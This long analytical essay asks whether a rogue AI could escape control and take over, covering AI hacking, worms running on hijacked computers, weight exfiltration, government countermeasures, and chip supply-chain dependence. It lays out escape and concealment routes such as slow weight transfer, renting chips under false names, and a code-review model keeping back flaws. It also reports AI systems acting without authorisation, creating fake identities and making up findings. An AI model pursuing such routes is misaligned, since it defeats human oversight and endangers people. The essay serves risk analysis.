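Finding security flaws is the skill in which AI has come closest to the top level of RAND's scale of attackers. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting them. But RAND's top attackers are supposed to be years ahead of public knowledge, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether AI has caught up with them. The agencies could also use the same models.

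AI is also fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest solution of Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some reports compared this with the five months AISI took to build it, which means little because building a network is a different job from breaking into it and, as Thesis9 points out, nobody compared the models with human attackers. Still, 15 hours is very short next to the year RAND allows for even an ordinary state operation. Some of that year is spent on things AI can't easily speed up, such as waiting for an employee to carry an infected drive into a building.

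An AI's greatest advantage is probably the number of targets it can attack at once. At $168 per attack, the $10 million that RAND allows for one ordinary state operation would pay for about 60,000 runs like GPT-6.2 Astra's. Real networks would often take more work, and many attacks would fail, but even a thousand successes would be far more than a human team could manage.

Secrecy is a much weaker point. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, even though it had improved at other kinds of hacking. These scores aren't the odds of escaping notice on a real network, but they can illustrate a problem with attacking many targets. If each break-in has a 52% chance of staying hidden, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten all stay hidden is:

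0.52^10 ≈ 0.0014

That's about one in 700. If each break-in had a 99% chance of staying hidden, ten would all stay hidden 90% of the time, but a hundred would do so only 37% of the time. A spy can choose a few targets and be patient, but an AI that wanted to control the world would need many, and the discovery of one break-in could lead investigators to the rest.

The known cases are consistent with this. Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign, and AISI stopped Mythos 5 within about three days of its first unauthorised action. The NSA, by contrast, reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before anyone leaked it. But the known cases are a biased sample because they exclude any AI attack that nobody noticed.

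Agencies also recruit people, sometimes over many years, and an AI has no network of sources like this. Mythos 5 tried to create something similar with its fake identities, but a cautious volunteer stopped it. In some of the later simulations, it gave up on an attack because it could not get an email address or open an account. A state agency could easily get past these obstacles. But an AI could approach thousands of people with the effort an agency spends on one, and it would need only a few to help.

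AI is furthest behind intelligence agencies in physical access. NSA staff could open a parcel and change the router inside, and Stuxnet's makers got their program into a building with no internet connection. An AI would have to hire someone to do such things or trick them into it. Otherwise it could attack only machines it could reach through a network, which may exclude some that it would most need to control.

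### Defenders with the same models

Anthropic hopes AI will eventually give defenders a lasting advantage. The maker of a program can search it for flaws before releasing it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. In principle, defenders could find most of the flaws that an attacker's model would. But AI is also helping people write far more software, which may contain new flaws.

Fixes only work once people install them. If a company takes 30 days to install a fix, and attackers need 20 days to work out from the fix how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even though the software maker did everything right. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to connect less of their equipment to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies'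 *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely. If a hospital lets an AI change its computers overnight, the AI could shut down the wards by mistake, a risk that attackers don't have to worry about. Chismon's argument is persuasive for hospitals and power companies, which often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off, but less so for browsers and phones, whose makers can update hundreds of millions of devices automatically.

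A hostile AI might even be the one the defenders were using. Companies increasingly rely on a few leading models to check their code. A model secretly seeking power could report 99 out of 100 flaws and keep the last for its own use, while still seeming very useful to the companies. Checking the code with a competitor's model would make this harder, since that model might find the missing flaw. Planting flaws in the code would also help test whether the first model reports what it finds.

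### What hacking alone could achieve

An AI with no safeguards and the abilities models showed in 2026 could probably steal a lot of secrets and money. It could read a government's messages, learn which officials might accept a bribe, and damage equipment in many places at once. It wouldn't need an intelligence agency's staff or budget for most of this, so premise 1, that an AI must match the strongest institutions, is too strong when applied to hacking.

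But the AI would then face the same problem as the NSA, which is that stealing secrets and breaking machines doesn't make anyone obey. If an AI broke into a defence ministry, it could delay orders or send false ones, which might be disastrous during a war. Officers would soon start checking orders by telephone or in person, and they would still command the soldiers. The same problem limits blackmail. An AI could threaten to cut off a country's electricity, but it would have to show that it could, and engineers would then start looking for how it got in.

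An AI would also have trouble keeping a lead in hacking. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first score on The Last Ones about a month later. If several companies and governments have models of similar ability, each can look for the others' intrusions. An AI far ahead of all of them could do more, but it would still have to use its access to computers to gain control over people before they rebuilt their systems.

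Computing power might be the most useful thing for an AI to steal, because with enough of it the AI could keep running after its developer tried to shut it down. Money is hard to spend without attracting attention, and secrets lose value once their owners change their plans.

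## An AI running on other people's computers

An AI that copied itself onto thousands of hijacked computers might keep running after its developer switched off the original. People could still cut its power in principle, as premise 4 of the sceptical argument says, but they would first have to find out which machines it was using.

### The 2011 exchange

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion where Alexander Kruel imagined modern scientists attacking Rome, one commenter thought an AI could probably take over a few hundred computers easily and use them to break into more. The commenter argued that people then couldn't remove the AI without severely disrupting the internet, because they wouldn't know which computers it had taken over. The AI could also spread simple viruses that would reassemble it whenever the network came back. The commenter expected a few hundred computers to be enough to run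 an AI within a few decades, if they weren't already, and thought a single computer might eventually be enough.

A second commenter was unconvinced, arguing that ordinary computers have slow and unreliable connections, so a hundred of them might not do even ten times the work of one. The commenter also argued that each attack works on only some machines, so an AI would have to try many attacks, and researchers' decoy computers would detect them. A correct program, the commenter added, stays correct however clever the attacker is. The commenter was willing to bet that within ten years most systems would be safe from remote attack unless a user made a mistake. Kruel objected that the AI would have to take over its first few hundred computers using only the computing power it started with.

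The prediction that computers would become secure has not come true. WannaCry spread between Windows computers in 2017 without anybody clicking on anything, and in 2026 an AI model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system. Programmers can prove that a piece of software is free of certain kinds of flaw, but they have rarely done so for the software on ordinary computers. AI may make such proofs easy, and the prediction could then come true later than expected.

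The second commenter also doubted that a useful AI would fit on one machine, partly because the language programs of the time already needed more memory than one machine had. Today a good laptop can run a model that writes fluent text. The point about slow connections has held up much better, because AI models run well across many chips only when very fast cables link them.

### Conficker

The case of Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), shows that people can disable a network of hijacked computers without removing the malicious program from them. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft fixed the flaw that Conficker exploited, and the worm appeared four weeks later. In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix, by one security firm's estimate. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland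 Security, estimates that 5 to 13 million computers were infected a year after the outbreak.

The infected computers needed instructions from the worm's author. Every day, each computer generated the same list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them, so the author could give millions of computers new instructions by registering just one address. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list. Microsoft, other companies, academics and internet registries then formed a group that registered or blocked all 250 addresses each day before the author could use them.

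The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking across more than 100 countries. The group mostly succeeded, although nearly a million computers had already received the new version. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so if the group missed one, only about 1% of the computers would contact it that day. But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which blocking addresses couldn't prevent.

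The author never used the network for anything as destructive as researchers feared. In April 2009 the network began showing advertisements for fake antivirus software. Nearly a million people paid $50 to $100 for it, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

Cleaning the computers went much worse than blocking the addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group* quotes Rodney Joffe, who chaired the group, as saying that "the operation was a complete success, but the patient died". Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million machines still infected six years later, long after the attackers had given up. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but these didn't visibly speed up the cleaning. Some internet providers may not have bothered because the worm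 was harmless by then, so people would probably try harder against a dangerous AI.

Copies of an AI would be harder to disable than Conficker because they could decide what to do without orders from an author. But a leading AI model is vastly larger than Conficker, a small program that could run on almost any Windows computer.

### What a leading model needs

Developers don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but suppose that one has a trillion parameters, or weights, and that each takes up one byte. The model then needs 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, plus some room for the text it is working on. A good home computer for gaming might have 12 gigabytes on its graphics card:

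1,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 84 computers

Each computer would hold a different part of the model, so the computation for each token would have to pass through all 84 computers in turn. If each step over the internet takes 0.05 seconds, one token takes 84 × 0.05 = 4.2 seconds.

A data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold far more of the model. Thirteen would be enough, but servers usually contain eight, so the AI would need two servers, with 16 chips in total. In the AI newsletter *Import AI 467*, Clark quotes Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the current rental price of one such chip. The current price is therefore about $16,700 a year, or $1.90 an hour.

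| | Home computers | Rented servers |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for one model | 84 computers | 16 chips |
| Speed | One token every 4.2 seconds | 103 tokens per second, if they match Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time for a task of 100,000 tokens | 4.9 days | 16 minutes |
| Price | Nothing, if stolen | About $30 an hour |

Home computers are also unreliable because their owners switch them off. If each has a 99% chance of staying on for the next hour, the chance that all 84 do is 0.99^84, or about 43%. The AI could keep spares ready, but then it would need even more computers.

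A network the size of Conficker would still be much weaker than a data centre. Suppose it had 10 million computers and that one in ten had a suitable graphics card. That would be enough for about 11,900 chains of 84. While one computer in a chain is working on one copy's token, the others can work on different copies' tokens, so suppose each chain could run 100 copies:

11,900 × 100 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 283,000 tokens per second

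The network would run more than a million copies, but together they would write only as much text as about 2,800 copies running at normal speed. A leading developer's training hardware could run millions of copies at normal speed.

This estimate depends on the size of the model. If engineers compressed each parameter to half a byte, the AI would need half as many computers and each token would take half as long. A model small enough for one graphics card would avoid the slow connections, but it would be much less capable.

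The 2011 commenter who expected an AI to take over hundreds of computers also thought that earning money would work at least as well as hacking, and these prices suggest the commenter was right. WannaCry's makers collected about $140,000, which would rent 16 chips for six months. The AI would need an account and a way to pay, and might have to pass identity checks, but it would get much faster hardware, whose owner would have no reason to complain.

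### Staying hidden

The Rendon Group notes that Conficker avoided detection partly by using little of each computer's processing power and network connection. An AI could do the same only by doing less work. A graphics card that draws 300 watts around the clock uses about 7 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly a quarter of what an average American household uses. The AI could free up the computer whenever the owner wanted it, but the heat, fan noise and electricity bill might still alert the owner.

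Suppose an AI needs the computing power of 1,000 computers running full time, and 10% of the owners (100) notice something each month. If the AI used each computer only a twentieth of the time, it would need 20,000 computers. Even if only 0.1% of those owners noticed something each month, that would still be 20 owners, and one good report could be enough to start an investigation.

It might not matter much if people noticed the AI, as long as nobody realised what it was. One of the 2011 commenters pointed out that it would only have to look like the other malicious programs already on the internet. Security companies find new ones every day and don't treat each one as an emergency.

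An AI whose only goal was to survive could therefore keep a few copies on scattered servers, perhaps for years. To take over, it would also have to do research, break into well-defended networks or deal with large numbers of people, and most of that takes a lot of computing power. The second commenter similarly argued in 2011 that an AI loose on the internet is much less of a threat if it improves itself more slowly than human civilisation advances. Such an AI could wait for better chips or smaller models, but everyone else would have them too.

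### A worm with its own AI model

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype worm that uses an AI model to choose its attacks. The earlier worm WannaCry could use only the attack its makers had built in, so installing one fix protected a computer from it. The prototype can try a different attack on each computer, and it runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), so no AI company can cut it off.

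The researchers released the prototype into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Windows computers, Linux servers and small connected devices. They had given every machine at least one type of weakness common in real company networks. In 15 week-long runs without human help, the prototype on average took full control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. It also used published descriptions to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended.

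Individual attacks often failed, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. Clark multiplies the success rates of the separate stages and gets about 37% for a complete attack. If every attempt had the same independent chance, three attempts would succeed 75% of the time:

1 − 0.63^3 ≈ 0.75

The prototype reached only 62% of the machines in a week of repeated attempts, so some must have been much harder to attack than others. A newer model of the same size would probably make fewer coding mistakes.

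In some ways, the test was easier than a real attack would be. Every machine had a planted weakness, and 5 of the 33 counted as having a chip powerful enough to run the model, which is probably more than in most offices. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of chips during the main test. In a separate test, the prototype installed the model on a captured machine and started a new copy there in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the prototype hide, so the results can't show how long it would last once somebody was looking for it.

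The prototype's model came out in 2025 and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. Guan and colleagues say leading models are too large for a worm to carry. For now, the AI that can spread most easily is much weaker than the AI people worry about most. But the prototype would be harder to contain than Conficker. It has no list of addresses for defenders to block, and if they clean some machines, copies on others can reinfect them.

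### Getting out of the developer's data centre

Anyone can download an open model, but a leading company's model would have to copy itself out of the company's data centre or run there without permission. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, judged in May that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but couldn't sustain it against serious countermeasures (*Progress Report*, 2026).

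The company might notice the AI copying its model to outside computers. Sending a 1,000-gigabyte file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 2.2 hours, and a company can limit or monitor large transfers. The AI could send the file slowly in small pieces, but would then have to avoid detection for weeks. It might do better to persuade an employee to help, or to wait until somebody else stole the model.

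### Last resorts and what they would cost

Governments might have to act against an AI that had already escaped. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which the AI is spreading around the world, can survive without human maintenance and threatens people on a huge scale.

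The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take 150 explosions to affect a tenth of the world's land strongly. Buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, especially in data centres, while long power lines would be more exposed. People could lose electricity and communications while the AI survived on shielded machines. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and fire back.

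Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it can't be done from one place. Governments could disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Most lookups would then fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Governments could also order the largest network companies to stop directing traffic, although most of those companies are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes.

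Shutting down the internet would harm people almost immediately, because banks, emergency services, traffic control, power stations and armed forces all depend on it to some extent. The harm would grow the longer the internet stayed off. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some could fill up computers so that the rogue AI had no room to run, which would presumably also slow those computers down for their owners. Others could hunt for the AI and delete it. A hunter might itself escape human control, and restrictions to prevent this might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. Vermeer still thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built them. One advantage is that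 defenders could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from many different machines. Judging by the estimate for hijacked home computers, this advantage could be very large.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should prepare together before a crisis and try to prevent one. A government might also hesitate because it didn't know what it was fighting. Few leaders would shut down their own country's internet if the attacker might be a criminal gang. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, people playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was responsible.

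The study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a single data centre, because they wouldn't reach the whole world. They might be enough against a leading model, which would need data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, because relatively few companies own those chips in large numbers. But if the AI had rented its chips under a false name, those companies would first have to work out which customer it was.

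## The chips, power and labour that keep AI running

An AI that rents chips under a false name still depends on the people who make them and keep the electricity on. Premise 4 of the sceptical argument rests on this dependence. Alexander Kruel's point that a smartphone takes a whole civilisation to produce applies even more to AI chips. How well this protects people depends on how soon a work stoppage would disrupt the AI, and on whether these workers would be able to stop.

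### From quartz to electricity

Chip plants build circuits on wafers, thin discs cut from a crystal of very pure silicon. Five companies make most of the world's wafers. They grow the crystals from molten silicon in crucibles made of high-purity quartz. Most of the quartz that is pure enough comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, where two companies mine it. Hurricane Helene stopped both companies' mining in September 2024, but they restarted within weeks. Chip production continued, presumably because their customers had stocks.

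The next step needs a lithography machine, which uses light to print the pattern of a circuit on the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors in these machines. If ASML disappeared, the machines it has already sold would keep working for a while, but without its engineers to service them, breakdowns would probably start to add up within months.

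TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's AI chips. A wafer spends about three months in the plant and passes through hundreds of machines that need constant adjustment. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC's staff had more than 70% of the equipment running again within ten hours, which nobody else could have done. AI chips also need fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

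If all these companies closed, an AI would get no new chips, but it could keep running on the ones it had. A power cut would affect it much sooner. A data centre usually has enough battery power for a few minutes and enough diesel for a day or two. Grid operators have to match supply to demand from second to second. If everyone in the power industry vanished, most gas and coal plants would probably stop within days. Some dams might run unattended for weeks, and solar panels for years.

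| Link | Who does the work | How concentrated it is | How soon its loss would matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Two mining companies | Mostly one small town | Months, for new chips |
| Silicon wafers | Five main companies | High | Months, for new chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML and its suppliers | One seller of the most advanced machines | Months, as machines broke down |
| Chip plants | Chiefly TSMC | About nine tenths of the most advanced processors | Years, as old chips wore out |
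| Data centres | Technicians at cloud and AI companies | A few companies own most AI chips | Days to weeks, as cooling and servers failed |
| Power stations, grids and their repair crews | Millions of people at thousands of companies | Low | A day or two, once the diesel ran out |

These times are rough, but they suggest that losing the most concentrated parts of the supply chain would take the longest to harm an AI. A few governments could stop an AI population from growing by closing ASML or TSMC, but the copies already running might not be affected for years. People would have to cut off the electricity to stop those copies quickly.

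### Heninger's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger, in a post for the research group AI Impacts, replied that the AI would not have won, because killing everyone in a society like today's would also destroy the AI. The power grid would fail, and nobody would replace the AI's chips, which Heninger says last about five to seven years.

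Heninger argues that an AI that relied on learning all the necessary work itself would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but most people can't run a chip plant. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it making its own semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force experts to work for it, but it would need all the relevant ones, and they are scattered across the world.

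The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them might not care whether it survived, though Heninger points out that it would also have less reason to seize power. He accepts that some people commit murder and then suicide, and that an AI might do the same.

A commenter complained that Heninger had missed some obvious partial solutions because he never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side. The argument also assumes that the AI has a better option than killing everyone. Suppose an AI believes that its developer is 95% likely to delete it, and that it would have a 10% chance of surviving without people. Killing everyone would raise its chance of survival from 5% to 10%. An AI might also overestimate its own skills, as Claude did when it reported made-up findings during the Chinese espionage campaign. Heninger's argument is therefore a good reason to expect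 a competent AI to keep people alive for now, but it doesn't guarantee that every AI would.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used for his population of copies, proposed *self-sufficient AI* as the milestone at which this protection would end. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra would rather forecast this than AGI, because people can keep arguing about whether AGI has already arrived.

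Such a population would first have to keep its existing machines running, which means repairing power lines, buildings and the robots that do the repairs. It could then grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually it would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and prepare for rare disasters such as solar storms.

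The definition depends on what people have already built. An AI might be clever enough to run every power station through robots, but if people still did that work, it could fail to build enough robots in time after those people died. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between what AI can do and what it has been set up to do to last long. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will automate their own work as soon as they can, and regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay them by no more than a couple of years.

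Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. She also expects a confusing period before then, in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without the remaining people.

### Cotra's debate with Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated this forecast with Cotra in *Asterisk* magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that self-sufficient AI arrives within 20 years, and a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives. His median estimate is 50 years.

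Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robot hands. Lee argues that dancing is fairly easy for a robot but picking something up without crushing it is hard, because the robot has to apply exactly the right force. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could even record what a hand feels, so there is little data to train robots on. But robots may not need human touch, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for the limits of their cameras. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are not very useful mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

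Lee considers durability at least as important. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels moving at four miles an hour. They already worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he wrote then that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects repairs, human labour and thin profits.

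The example is useful because the technology didn't need another breakthrough. But a robot that speeds up the building of a chip plant could be worth far more than one that saves its owner a few dollars by delivering lunch, so companies would put up with constant repairs, at least for a while.

Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

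Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that companies will find much left to automate, since he expects that chipmakers have already automated most of the routine work and that what remains is fixing unusual problems. Cotra replies that TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips, so companies could make plenty of money by removing any shortage of skilled people.

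TSMC's first plant in Arizona gives some support to both. The company postponed production from 2024 to 2025, partly because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The know-how was hard to move, but moving it took about a year longer than planned, rather than decades. However, the experts were alive and willing to teach, and an AI that killed them first would face Lee's version of the problem.

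Toyota is already trying to teach robots this kind of skill. *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (Blake, 2026) describes ELEY, a humanoid robot that learns craft skills from the company's workers. ELEY took about 1,500 attempts over two weeks to learn to fold T-shirts almost perfectly. If an industry had 10,000 such tasks and each took two weeks, one robot would need almost 400 years to learn them all. A thousand robots could do it in 20 weeks and then share what they had learned. But repairing a lithography machine is much harder than folding a T-shirt, and each robot would need a skilled teacher.

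Cotra's forecast depends on more than robots. She thinks a superintelligence might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines, and that it's hard to show this is very unlikely. Lee expects such a technology to take decades to develop. Evidence about today's robots can't settle that part of their disagreement.

### Counting the robots

Cotra and Lee both named the number of humanoid robots as something to watch, and Lee said a rapid rise would be a sign that he was wrong. In the debate, Cotra used a figure of 10,000 a year. Companies shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026), and the number has risen sharply since.

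Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 and projected more than 50,000 for the year. Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports the firm's newest figures, which add more than 16,000 in the third quarter and bring the nine-month total to over 38,000. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000.

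Other counts differ a lot. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100 shipments for the first half of the year. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that gives more than 40,000 for China alone. The counts may cover different machines, since some robots sold as humanoids have wheels instead of legs. Even the lowest count is almost four times the same source's figure for the first half of 2025.

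Suppose that companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, as in a hypothetical case that Cotra put to Lee. The total by the end of 2035 would be:

50,000 × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 51 million

TechNode reports a projection of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which is growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, the total would be:

50,000 × (1.7^10 − 1) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14 million

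These totals depend on how long the robots last. If each one lasts two years, only those built in 2034 and 2035 will still be working at the end of 2035, which is about 38 million robots with doubling and 9 million at the slower rate. Lee guessed that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, easily repaired robots, and he doesn't think a good prototype exists yet.

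The robots' uses support Lee more than their number does. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, together about 4,000 robots. Industrial use still consists mostly of pilot projects, according to a Counterpoint analyst cited by Infox.ru. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

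A robot that works at half a person's speed may be good enough for some jobs, because in a 120-hour week it does as much as one and a half full-time employees. But this applies only to tasks the robot can do at all, and somebody has to repair it. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer by Counterpoint's count for the first half of the year, called a working prototype, mass production and long-term maintenance "entirely separate challenges" in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Sales figures are evidence about mass production but provide little evidence about long-term maintenance.

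Counting only humanoids also leaves out most automation. MERICS reports that China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than 40 for every humanoid. Toyota plans to put 400,000 robots into its own and its suppliers' plants from 2028, but according to The Village Ukraine's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026), these include robots other than humanoids and replacements for existing equipment. Lee expects that a simple machine will usually do 95 to 99% of a job, while a person carries the parts to it and fixes it when it breaks. Production could then grow enormously without ever becoming independent of people.

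Robots add another concentrated industry to AI's supply chain. According to TechNode, Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. To build a robot workforce, an AI in an American data centre would, for now, have to buy nearly all of its robots from China.

### Byrnes's small start

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks these requirements are overstated. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that almost as soon as AGI exists, it will be able to survive indefinitely without people. He argues that it would not need to take over a working economy, because it could wipe out humanity after very little preparation and rebuild from what was left.

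In a discussion with a sceptic, Byrnes described how this might begin. In his scenario, everyone is dead, and one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The robots build more robots from scrap, and whenever they find another chip and panel, the AI starts another copy of itself. Solar panels can last 30 years, and Byrnes thinks chips would last for decades if the AI kept them cool and clean. Cheap robots without fingers can already cook a meal when a person controls them, so the AI could presumably use them to do the same.

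The AI would eventually have to make new chips, but Byrnes thinks it could use a much simpler process than today's chipmakers do. Electron beams can draw finer patterns than ASML's machines, and the equipment is far easier to build. Companies don't make chips this way because it's extremely slow. An ASML machine can pattern 200 wafers in an hour. If an electron-beam machine took 100 hours to pattern one, the AI would need 20,000 of them to replace a single ASML machine. Byrnes accepts that the AI might need warehouses full of millions of machines, but he thinks it would have the time and space because nobody would be competing with it.

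The sceptic first objected that power stations would fail within days or weeks, long before the AI could rebuild anything. But Byrnes had chosen solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Once the sceptic realised this, he agreed that such an AI could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and painfully.

He may have conceded too much, because the argument depends on how little hardware the AI needs. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that runs on something like one gaming chip, and he doesn't think today's large language models will ever become that kind of AI. A 300-watt gaming chip would need four or five ordinary solar panels, plus batteries, since a 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 data-centre chips, which would draw around 11,000 watts and need 160 panels. Large solar farms have far more panels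 than that, so power wouldn't rule out even today's kind of AI, but two robots would have much more work to do before the first copy could run.

Worn-out chips are a smaller problem than Heninger's figure suggests. Suppose 100 million usable chips survive, they last six years on average and the same share fails every year. After 20 years, about 3.6% would still work:

100 million × e^(−20/6) ≈ 3.6 million

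The remaining chips could run 3.6 million copies of Byrnes's AI, or 220,000 copies of a model that needed 16 chips per copy. If most chips wore out at about the same age, far fewer would remain, although the AI could keep some switched off as spares.

The robots are the weaker part of the plan. If each of two robots is broken a tenth of the time, both will be broken 1% of the time, with nothing left to repair them. An AI could reduce this risk by starting with a hundred robots. But today's machines depend on spare parts from factories that would have closed, and nobody has shown that robots can keep one another working for years on scrap. The AI would also have to be sure that everyone was dead, since a few survivors could smash its panels.

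Byrnes's plan weakens Heninger's claim that people would notice the preparations. An AI that had to practise making advanced chips would attract attention, but one that only had to practise repairing robots and wiring up solar panels could do so in an ordinary robotics laboratory, with its developer's approval. It still could not practise the later steps, so killing everyone would remain a gamble. An AI in no immediate danger would be safer leaving people alive and getting them to work for it.

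### Human workers under AI direction

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which people still do some physical work but no longer need to understand it. They wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, because the AI would have to replace experts but not manual workers. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

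Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people an AI would still need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are spread across so many places. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the other 1%. It's also hard to separate the AI industry from the rest of the economy, because TSMC's staff need food, roads and hospitals, and so do the people who supply those.

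Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee seemed to agree. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. The number matters for takeover because an AI that needs ten million people has to control or satisfy whole countries, but one that needs a thousand could get by with a small group it had bribed or threatened.

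Lee may be optimistic in hoping that people would refuse. Delivery drivers and warehouse workers already get many of their instructions from software. Most employees of large companies have never met the owners, and a technician who gets good instructions and regular pay might not know, or ask, whether an AI made the final decisions.

### Dependence and control

If Heninger's argument is right, an AI would have a reason not to exterminate people early, but people could still lose control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work.

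Human rulers have always depended on other people's labour. No king grew all his own food, and the East India Company ruled India with Indian soldiers and Indian taxes. Stalin became a dictator without superhuman abilities, and Byrnes asked his sceptic why an AI couldn't do the same. The sceptic replied that he expected a successful AI takeover to happen that way, slowly and through alliances. Stalin inherited a state that other people had built and kept running, so he never had to create an economy of his own.

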